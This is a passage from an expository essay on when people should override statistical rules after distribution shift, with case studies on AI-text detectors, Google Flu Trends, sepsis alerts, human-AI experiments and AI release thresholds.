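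Like the bank's refusals, overrides can keep outcomes out of the record. A court can partly solve this by having judges write down their disagreements for a trial period without acting on them. When a judge would detain someone whom the algorithm would release, the court releases the person and sees what happens. The opposite disagreement is harder to check, because the court has to release someone whom the algorithm rates as dangerous. During the trial period, some genuine exceptions will be treated as ordinary cases, and people may be hurt.

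Pooling every judge's disagreements, as the bank could pool its dissents, would give an answer sooner. Angelova and colleagues recommend giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges use. But neither step would show which judges can recognise an exception that nobody has named yet.

Even a good record goes out of date. A judge who could beat a simple points system may not beat its replacement, and success on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In some jobs nobody can build a record. Someone who proposes two overrides a year would need 75 years to reach 150, so an organisation can assess those overrides only by the reasons given for them.

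## How rules fail when the situation is new

A formula's record shows how well it predicts on the kinds of cases researchers tested. On other cases, it can fail in two ways that people often confuse. The cinema equation is wrong about one professor if he has broken his leg, but it is wrong about everybody if there is a fire at the cinema.

Let *X* stand for the facts a rule uses, *Y* for the outcome and *Z* for a fact the rule leaves out. The rule estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the facts it uses. In a broken-leg case,

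P(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) ≠ P(*Y* | *X*).

For the professor, the left side is about 0.02 and the right side is 0.90. Both figures are correct, because 0.90 is an average over academics like him and nearly all of them can walk. In a new situation the average itself may be wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as any change in how the facts and the outcome occur together:

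P_new(*X*, *Y*) ≠ P_old(*X*, *Y*).

After such a change, every output of the rule is suspect until someone finds out what has changed.

When an exception becomes common enough, the situation itself has changed. If half of all academics had a broken leg, the chance of one going to the cinema would fall from 0.90 to about 0.46, and the equation would be wrong about anyone whose legs nobody had checked. Something similar happens with rules that score parolees or borrowers from a table of recorded facts. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the relation between facts and outcomes often changes in such data because the table leaves out variables that matter.

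A fact that affects one case, such as a broken leg, justifies overriding the rule in that case, but a change that affects every case calls for a new rule. Someone who overrides a rule in a few cases because "the world has changed" is still relying on it in all the others, which makes sense only if the change affects those few more than the rest.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a clinic gives antibiotics to every patient with a fever and to nobody else. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a bacterial infection. Fever occurs in 150 of them (75%) and in 80 of the other 800 (10%). So 230 patients have a fever, and 65% of those are infected, compared with 6.5% of the patients without a fever. The clinic makes the right decision for 870 patients.

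In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so P(*X*) changes but P(*Y* | *X*) does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social media platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either one, but the platforms attract different posts. In the clinic, the number of patients with a fever might double to 460 while 65% of them are still infected. The number of correct decisions falls to 805 because more patients are in the group that is harder to diagnose. The rule is still usable, since its probabilities are right and treating patients with a fever is still the best policy.

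That conclusion depends on the rule describing the relation correctly for the new cases. *Shift Happens* points out that a change in the mix of cases can make any rule perform worse if it falls short of the best possible one. A formula that adds the same amount of risk for each year of age may work well for patients between 40 and 60 but badly for a ward of 90-year-olds, even if age still affects health in the same way.

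When the base rate changes, which is called prior probability shift, P(*Y*) changes but P(*X* | *Y*) does not. Suppose only 40 patients in 1,000 are now infected. Fever still occurs in 75% of infected patients (30 people) and in 10% of the other 960 (96 people), so only 24% of the patients with a fever are infected. The clinic can correct for this using Bayes' theorem, without refitting anything. The overall odds of infection have fallen to a sixth of what they were, from 1:4 to 1:24, so the odds for a patient with a fever also fall to a sixth, from 150:80 to 25:80, which is the same 24%.

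In a changed relation, or concept shift, P(*Y* | *X*) itself is different. Suppose people stay at home and catch fewer bacterial infections, while a new virus gives many of them a fever. The clinic again has 230 patients with a fever, but only 30 of them have a bacterial infection. Another 50 patients have a bacterial infection without a fever. The rule now gives the right decision for 750 of the 1,000 patients, while treating nobody would be right for 920.

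| Situation | Patients with a fever | Share of them infected | Correct decisions under the rule | Correct decisions under the best policy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 230 | 65% | 870 | 870 | None |
| Changed mix | 460 | 65% | 805 | 805 | None, if the rule has the relation right |
| Changed base rate | 126 | 24% | 894 | 960 | Adjust for the new base rate |
| Changed relation | 230 | 13% | 750 | 920 | Refit on new outcomes, or stop using it |

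The percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide to whether a rule still works. When the base rate falls, the clinic's accuracy goes up, even though three out of four of its prescriptions are now unnecessary. A changed relation is the change that ruins a rule, because people cannot learn the new relation from old data. Often the mix changes at the same time. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) leaves that combination out of its experiments because nothing then stays constant between the old cases and the new, which makes the problem "essentially unlearnable".

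### Why the inputs give no warning

Suppose the clinic notices that fevers have doubled from 230 to 460 and has no test results yet. If only the mix of patients has changed, 65% of those with a fever are infected. If the base rate has risen instead, it must have reached about 55% to produce so many fevers, and 90% of these patients are infected. If a virus has caused the extra 230 fevers, 33% are infected. The clinic would see the same 460 fevers in each case, but it should treat all of these patients under the first two explanations and none under the third.

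Counting more fevers would not help. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a changed mix from a changed base rate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without outcomes for the new cases, we can estimate a rule's accuracy on them only if we restrict the kind of rule or assume enough about the shift to determine the new relation between facts and outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a larger sample of new cases measures the mix more exactly but does not help identify which relation produced it. Guarantees become possible again if we have good reason to think that only the mix, or only the base rate, has changed, but that reason has to come from knowledge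 about the world, such as news of a virus.

A few outcomes can show that a rule no longer holds, which inputs alone cannot show, however many there are. If the clinic tested 20 patients with a fever and found a bacterial infection in six or fewer, it could be fairly sure that the old figure of 65% no longer held, because if it did, a result that low would occur less than once in 500 times. A changed situation is easier to investigate this way than a claimed exception, because the change affects every case and each new outcome is evidence about it, whereas a clinic could wait years for a second patient like Jones. The difficulty is that outcomes take time to learn, days for an infection and years for a parolee.

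### Detectors of AI-written text

A rule can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as a recent failure shows. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a standard language model, RoBERTa, to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a text. On familiar material, with the cut-off set so that the model mislabelled 1% of human-written peer reviews, it caught 99.9% of the machine-written ones.

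They then used a collection with ten kinds of text, including news summaries, restaurant reviews and stories. They trained a detector on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. The same AI models wrote the machine texts throughout, so only the subject and style were new. The detectors gave 3,019 of 5,000 texts by people (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so a teacher who treated 0.95 as proof would have made false accusations about most of them.

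The scores gave no warning that the detectors were failing on new kinds of text. Across the 10,000 human and machine texts, 99.4% of the scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of those were on the correct side. The fixed threshold was unreliable, yet the average AUC was still 0.93 because machine-written texts generally scored even higher than human ones of the same kind. If someone had known enough about each new kind of text to reset the threshold so that only 1% of human writing crossed it, the detectors would have caught 59% of the machine texts, compared with 80% on familiar kinds.

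This is closest to a changed mix, since where the tester found a given text does not affect how likely it is that a machine wrote it. The detectors had evidently learned signs that worked for nine kinds of text but failed on the tenth. Training on more collections did not close the gap. Adapting the detectors to each new kind of text, using ten labelled examples written by people and ten by machines, raised the catch rate from 59% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 69%.

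However, a rule does not always fail in a new situation. Shen and colleagues applied a detector trained on all ten kinds to a separate collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, on topics such as finance and medicine. Its AUC was 0.99, and it caught 90% of the machine texts at the same 1% error rate. It did better on this collection, where both the subjects and the source of the machine text were new, than the other detectors had done when only the subject changed. But a detector trained on peer reviews and tested on the ten-part collection had an AUC of 0.53, little better than guessing. It would have been hard to predict from the descriptions alone which detector would work well on the new texts.

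### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Its developers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With so many candidates, some good matches were bound to be coincidences. Searches about high school basketball tracked the flu closely because both peak in winter, and the developers had to remove them by hand.

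Google Flu Trends first failed in 2009, when it missed a swine flu epidemic that spread outside the usual season. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists this failure as an example of dataset shift. Google revised the model, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. By early 2013 it was estimating more than double the CDC's figure, as Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recall in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

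A likely cause is that Google had changed its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed "fever" or "cough". This would have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu, changing the relation between *X* and *Y*. Alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 may have added to the problem, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates.

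The CDC published its own figures after a delay of about two weeks, so anyone could see the errors in Google's estimates, and one week's error helped to predict the next. In that period, a simple projection from the CDC's old figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. A formula that combined the two and corrected for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. Google updated the model again in late 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. Google's model did fail, but the best replacement anyone demonstrated was another formula, fitted to recent outcomes.

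### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic Systems to alert staff to patients who may be developing it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model triggered alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

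The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a reason for the drop besides the move to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. In any hospital, a model that picks up signs of the staff's suspicions will look much better on Epic's test than on Michigan's. Part of the gap therefore comes from a change in what counts as *Y*, and nobody has separated that part from the rest.

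The pandemic brought a more sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

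According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of the committee that decided to switch off the alerts, COVID-19 had fundamentally altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, since the virus causes fever without bacteria. But Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Similarly, alerts at the clinic with 460 fevers could have increased because the mix of patients changed, because fever came to indicate something different, or both. Switching the alerts off could still have been sensible if the staff had no time to answer them.

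Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Retuning and redesign restored much of the lost accuracy, although 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis.

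The new version still has no single threshold that works everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at two county emergency departments in 2023, the old model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window and gave half of its warnings at or after the onset of sepsis.

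### The argument for override and its missing premise

These failures support a serious argument for letting people overrule a rule when the situation is new. A rule gives an answer for any input of the right form, even if the case is unlike those it was built on. The text detectors, for example, gave equally confident answers on familiar and unfamiliar writing. A nurse can also know that there is a pandemic, which the sepsis model had no input for.

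The comparisons that favour formulas mostly tested them on cases from familiar populations, so they do not show how well formulas work in new situations. Even in cross-validation, the new cases typically come from the same source as the old ones. A formula for predicting college grades could do better than human judges in many such comparisons, and its accuracy after the college changed its courses and admissions policy would still be unknown.

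The best-known defenders of formulas accepted this. In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote that users should periodically re-evaluate even a successful formula in its own setting, and should not apply it mindlessly in a new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took a similar view, according to a summary in the blog post *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009). They held that an algorithm is suitable only if there is a body of similar cases to learn from and changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and that its users should watch closely for such changes.

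A rule alone gives no sign that a case is outside its range, but an organisation can add a second check that measures how unusual each case is. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* and would send the unusual cases to people. Such a check would flag a text or a patient unlike any in the training data. It would miss an ordinary-looking fever that meant something different because of a virus, and it might send people many cases that the rule would have got right, like the answers on finance and medicine.

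Staff reports are another check. The letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommends that clinicians report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgment, and that hospitals make this easy. If many nurses on different wards start to disagree with the same model in the same direction, something has probably changed. But people's judgment can also change when the situation has not. The bail judges who became stricter after a shocking case would have raised a false alarm about the next defendants. Such reports are a good reason to check recent outcomes, and a hospital that cannot get outcomes quickly may have to switch the model off before it can check them.

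Rules can fail in new situations, but that justifies an override only if the person who takes over does better than the rule. Gao and colleagues write that people "might generalize better" than machine learning and build this into their method, citing a study in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing unusual orders. As a general claim about new situations, this is an assumption, and Kahneman and Klein give a reason to doubt it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, and nobody has had that chance when the regularities have just changed.

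In the clinic with the new virus, a doctor who has not heard of it has learned over the years that a fever usually means bacteria, and so will agree with the rule about most of the 200 patients it treats needlessly. Suppose the virus lowers the doctor's overall accuracy from 80% to 60% and the rule's from 87% to 75%. The rule is now much less accurate than it was, but still more accurate than the doctor. A doctor who knows about the virus can easily beat the rule by ignoring fever until test results come in. But that applies to every patient in the clinic, so the clinic can adopt it as a new rule the same afternoon.

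## Whether people do better than rules in new situations

That doctor is imaginary, and only experiments can show whether real people do better than a rule that has become less accurate. Few researchers have run them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) discussed only two studies, both from 2021, of how people work with AI on cases unlike its training data.

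### Experiments on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that earlier experiments had favored AI by testing it on cases from the same source as its training data. They expected people to do better relative to AI on unfamiliar cases, because people would be better at noticing when a model had applied a pattern where it didn't hold.

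The study used three tasks. In the release task, people predicted whether a defendant freed before trial would break the terms of release. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The models for these two tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants counted as unfamiliar. In the profession task, people read a short online biography and chose one of five professions, and biographies under 281 characters counted as unfamiliar. For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares the model with the 216 people who worked without its help.

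| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead over people shrank in every task. In the release and reoffending tasks, it shrank only because the model's accuracy fell more than people's did. People's accuracy fell by about five points, to not far above the 50% they would have scored by guessing. In the profession task, people improved on the short biographies but were still eight points behind the model. The other participants had some help, such as the model's predictions, highlighted facts, or a tool that showed how changing a fact changed the prediction. No group significantly beat the model on unfamiliar cases in any task.

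The design gave people a good chance of outperforming the model, because Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits that would reduce the model's accuracy most. The models were also simple, even for 2021. But the participants were not judges, and they saw only the facts that the model used, so they could not have discovered a broken-leg exception. The cases were also unfamiliar only to the model, since most participants must have known plenty of people under 25. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about situations that are new to everybody, where people would lose that advantage.

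In the release task, people followed the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Most groups also followed its correct predictions less often on unfamiliar cases, so part of the drop came from general distrust of the model rather than skill at catching its errors.

The other study, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, found the opposite tendency. According to Lai and colleagues, it found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar to it, although the model was less accurate on such data. Liu and colleagues saw a weak version of this in the profession task and suggest that people relied on the model because a short text left them unsure of their own answer. A case that is hard for the model may also be hard for the person, who may then defer to the model when it is less trustworthy.

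More recent work confirms that a failing model can make people less accurate. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. When the quality of the advice dropped partway through a session, people's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, so people can adapt to a change in a tool they use, but only after making mistakes.

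### Forecasts during the pandemic

In April 2020, when COVID-19 was new even to experts, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each figure, people gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four true values on average, but the experts' ranges contained only 1.8. The experts did better than the public but still badly underestimated the pandemic.

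That survey did not include a statistical model. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared weekly forecasts that a group of researchers and volunteers made over the following winter with the combined forecast of many epidemic models. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the people's error score was 11% lower than the models' for new cases but 26% higher for deaths.

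This is the best evidence here that people can beat models in unsettled conditions. A plausible explanation is that models can learn the fairly regular delay between cases and deaths, while people can read in the news about new restrictions and changes in testing, which quickly affect case numbers. But by that winter the forecasters had months of data and weekly feedback on their forecasts, which the experts of April 2020 did not have.

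### Why experts can fail along with the rule

An expert and a rule often learn from the same past. If the past misleads them both, the expert will tend to be wrong when the rule is wrong, and those are the only cases where an override could help. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much this matters. They imagine a person who has a forecast *H* of some quantity *θ* and sees a model's forecast *A*, but does not know how accurate the model is on this kind of question. They scale *H* so that it is the best forecast the person could make alone.

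Let *δ* be the weakest link (covariance) between the model's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and *γ* the largest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors. Some positive weight on the model's forecast is then certain to reduce the average squared error if, and only if,

*γ* < *δ* × Var(*H* | *θ*) / Var(*H*).

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the person and the model tend to err in opposite directions, *γ* is negative, and any model with a dependable link to the truth will help. If they tend to err in the same direction, the model must be more informative, or the person less accurate, for the model to help. For example, when half the variation in the person's forecasts is error, *γ* must be less than half of *δ* for the model to help.

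The proof holds whichever forecaster is human. So if an organisation knows how accurate its rule is, but not how accurate an expert will be on a new kind of case, the same condition must be met before it can safely give the expert any weight. In a new situation the rule's accuracy is also uncertain, so a guarantee is even harder to get.

Byun and Wilder then measured how much people and language models share their errors. On 181 forecasting questions, the errors of expert forecasters and of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.96. When people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22. Byun and Wilder also told the models to reason differently from people or to correct for human mistakes. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

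The 0.96 probably exaggerates the overlap. If two forecasters both say 50% on a yes-or-no question, both will be off by 50 points in the same direction, whatever their reasons. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may share more errors with people than a formula fitted to parole records would. The lower figure is more believable, but even that puts people and models on the difficult side of the condition.

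Experts in a new situation also lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and they may not become less confident as a result. The pandemic experts gave ranges that were too narrow. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave too little weight to AI predictions, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

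### When reasoning from causes works

Defenders of human judgment can reply that people can reason about causes instead of relying on past patterns. On a Friday in late March 2020, a formula fitted to earlier years would have predicted a busy evening for a London restaurant. The manager knew that the government had ordered restaurants to close, and could predict an empty dining room without having lived through a pandemic before.

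The reply succeeds here because the closure has the features of a broken leg. Anyone could confirm the order, and it was almost certain to keep diners away, whatever the weather or the menu. The number of deaths by December, by contrast, depended on how fast the virus spread, how people changed their behaviour and what governments did, and each of these affected the others. Experts understood the causes well enough to know that the figure would be large, but not how large. Causal knowledge is a good reason to override a rule when it is enough to determine the answer. If the answer depends on the relative size of several effects, the expert is guessing at quantities that nobody has measured yet.

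People also find it easy to invent causes. Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud as they judged defendants. One rejected a prediction that a defendant charged with a drug offence would break the terms of release, because they considered such offences minor. Another could not see why the model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. Each explanation is believable, and only outcomes can show which is right.

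The closure order affected every case, as a fire at the cinema would, so a new rule was needed. Most good causal arguments about a new situation apply this broadly, and people can act on them, or manage without them, in several ways that don't rely on overriding a rule case by case.

### Equal weights and other simple rules

A simple rule may have less to lose when conditions change. It uses only which facts matter and in which direction, and these may stay the same even if the importance of each fact does not. Take two unrelated facts, measured on the same scale, that predict an outcome with true weights *b*₁ = 0.6 and *b*₂ = 0.2. If a rule gives them weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the outcome is on the same scale too, the correlation between its predictions and the outcome is

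*r* = (*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

The fitted rule keeps the weights 0.6 and 0.2 after the world has changed, and the simple rule counts both facts equally.

| What has changed | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The two facts swap importance | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| The stronger fact stops mattering | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The weaker fact stops mattering | 0.57 | 0.42 |
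| The stronger fact reverses direction | −0.51 | −0.28 |

Equal weights sacrifice little accuracy when nothing changes, and they reduce the loss of accuracy when the fitted rule has relied heavily on a fact that loses its predictive value. They do worse than the fitted rule if the weaker fact is the one that fails, and they don't help if a fact starts to point the other way. People must also know which facts to include and which way each one points. A tally ranks cases but doesn't give their probabilities. The clinic could still rank patients with a fever above the rest after the virus arrived, but it would need new test results to know that only 13% of them had a bacterial infection.

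After Dawes's 1979 work on equal weights, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed "fast and frugal" rules that use even less information. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable fact and moves on to the next fact only if the options tie. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on 20 prediction problems. Regression, which fits the weights, was right 77% of the time on the data used to fit it but 68% on fresh cases. An equal-weight tally fell from 73% to 69%, and take-the-best from 75% to 71%.

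These results show that simple rules work well when there are too few data to estimate weights reliably. They are often used to argue for simple rules in a changing world, but the new cases came from the same sources as the old ones. The case for using simple rules after a real change depends more on the kind of reasoning in the table, and on a guess about which facts are likely to fail.

### An alarm that hands cases to people

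Gao and colleagues propose an alarm that learns a boundary around the training cases and refers any case outside it to a person. The alarm doesn't need a theory of how the world has changed, but it helps only if the person does better than the rule on the flagged cases. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, a perfect alarm that sent every unfamiliar case to an unaided person would have raised accuracy on those cases from 55.0% to 55.9% in the release task but lowered it from 76.6% to 68.4% in the profession task.

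How a case is presented to the person also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model passed 122 low-confidence questions to people. It was right on only 46 of them, so it made sense to pass them on. But when people saw the model's two candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong and 77% of the time when it was right. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 29% of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Both results favour hiding the rule's answer until the person has recorded a view, as the Colorado child-welfare teams did.

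If people do see the rule's prediction, a warning can help. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes an online experiment in which people adjusted an algorithm's predictions. They treated ordinary and unusual cases too much alike, when they should have made larger changes in the unusual ones. People who saw a mixture of cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. A warning on unusual cases reduced the distance by 35% on average, and adding a reassuring note to ordinary ones raised the reduction to 49%. Because people did so much worse with a mixture, giving the unusual cases to staff who handle nothing else might also help.

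An earlier study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), showed users of medical models a score for how well each input matched the training data. The score helped them decide when to trust the output, and they learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They did this best with images and worst with motion data, which are hard to interpret. People may therefore depend most on the score when the data are hard to interpret, which is also when they are least able to check it.

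The alarm can also fail. More elaborate systems assign each case to either the model or the expert, depending on which they estimate is more likely to be right. Pearson, Alves and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a shift can disrupt this assignment, and they recommend switching between policies as uncertainty changes instead of relying on one. After a sudden change, an alarm may also flag most cases at once, when the staff who should receive them are already overworked.

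### Rebuilding the rule

The most direct remedy is to collect outcomes in the new situation and refit the rule, as Epic did for its sepsis model. The more the situation has changed, the fewer new outcomes it takes to improve on the old rule. If the infection rate among the clinic's patients with a fever has fallen from 65% to 13%, an estimate from ten new patients will usually be far closer to the truth than the old figure. If it has fallen only to 60%, the clinic needs about 96 new patients before its estimate is more accurate, on average, than the old one. These figures are for a single rate, and a formula with a dozen weights needs many more cases.

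Byun and Wilder tested whether weights learned on old topics still work on new ones. They combined human and model forecasts using weights fitted to all topics but one, then compared the error on the remaining topic with the error from weights fitted to part of that topic's own data. Across 14 topics, the borrowed weights had a larger average error on nine and a smaller one on five, though many of the differences were slight. For experiments about immigration attitudes and about race and ethnicity, the error was more than six times as large. For forecasting questions about prices, it was about half as large, perhaps because the borrowed weights were fitted to more data. Byun and Wilder found no reliable way to tell beforehand which topics the borrowed weights would do badly on. So an organisation that has measured how much weight its experts deserve cannot assume that the same weight will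 be right in a new field.

People can help rebuild a rule for a new setting before outcomes there are known. Lai and colleagues asked 240 people recruited online to act as moderators of internet comments. The participants searched for keywords, saw how a model classified example comments containing them, and listed the keywords for which they would trust it. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a listed keyword and the model classified it as toxic. When the model had learned from the same community's comments, this combination worked better than the model or keywords alone. When the model came from elsewhere, the combination still improved on the model, but it did no better than a simple rule based on keywords alone.

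Rebuilding a formula fails if conditions keep changing faster than outcomes come in. A parole board that must wait three years for outcomes can only fit its formula to people released at least three years ago.

### A cautious default

If nobody can confirm that the rule, the expert or a replacement is reliable, an organisation can choose the action that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong. A school that learns its AI-text detector fails on new kinds of writing can stop using the scores as evidence against students until someone has tested the detector on their essays. Choosing the least harmful action is also a rule, but it applies to every unfamiliar case, so nobody has to pick out the exceptions.

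Such a default makes sense when the chance that the rule is wrong is above the break-even threshold of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is again how many times worse it is to follow a wrong rule than to depart from a right one. In a new situation, people may know only that this chance is somewhere between, say, 5% and 60%. If *k* is 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so departing from the rule is right anywhere in that range. If *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 67%, so following the rule is right throughout. If *k* is 2, the threshold is 33%, and the organisation has to narrow the range before it can know what to do. Uncertainty therefore justifies a cautious default only when one kind of harm is much larger than the other.

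Sometimes no option is clearly the cautious one. A doctor who suspects sepsis can do harm by waiting or by giving unnecessary drugs. When hospitals cancelled routine surgery in 2020, they protected some patients from infection but left others waiting in pain. Caution can also prevent people from collecting the evidence they would need to relax it, as the bank's refusals did. An organisation that runs a small trial to keep collecting outcomes should decide in advance what result would lift the restriction. It also needs a fixed test for which cases count as new, so that staff can't invoke the default whenever they dislike the rule's answer.

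## AI release decisions: whether written thresholds can keep up

AI companies release new models several times a year, and each model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. If a company has written down in advance which models are too dangerous to release, someone can always object that it wrote the rule with a different kind of model in mind. The objection leads to an argument for letting the people in charge use their own judgment:

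1. AI capability is changing in ways that have no precedent.
2. Thresholds written in advance therefore misfire, either stopping harmless models or letting dangerous ones through.
3. The people who decide on a release can tell when a threshold has misfired.
4. When they depart from a threshold, they do more good than harm.

If all four premises were true, genuine exceptions would be common in this field, and Meehl's advice to override very seldom would not suit it. The argument covers both cautious overrides, in which a company holds back a model that its rule would allow, and permissive ones, in which it releases a model that its rule would stop. A bad threshold is not enough to justify either kind, because the people who replace it may do worse, like the doctor who had not heard of the new virus. The argument first requires that progress is unprecedented and that thresholds misfire, and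 there is now a fair amount of evidence about both.

### Jumps and trends

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, had already put the model's gains above the trend of earlier models.

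Test scores can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's odds of solving a puzzle slightly more than double every month, starting from 1 to 99. Its score is 1% at the start, 4% after two months, 16% after four, 46% after six and 79% after eight. If only the first and last scores were published, progress would look sudden, but those two scores can't show whether it was sudden or steady.

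METR has the best-known evidence of a regular trend. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

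The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

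Google DeepMind also said in October 2026 that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

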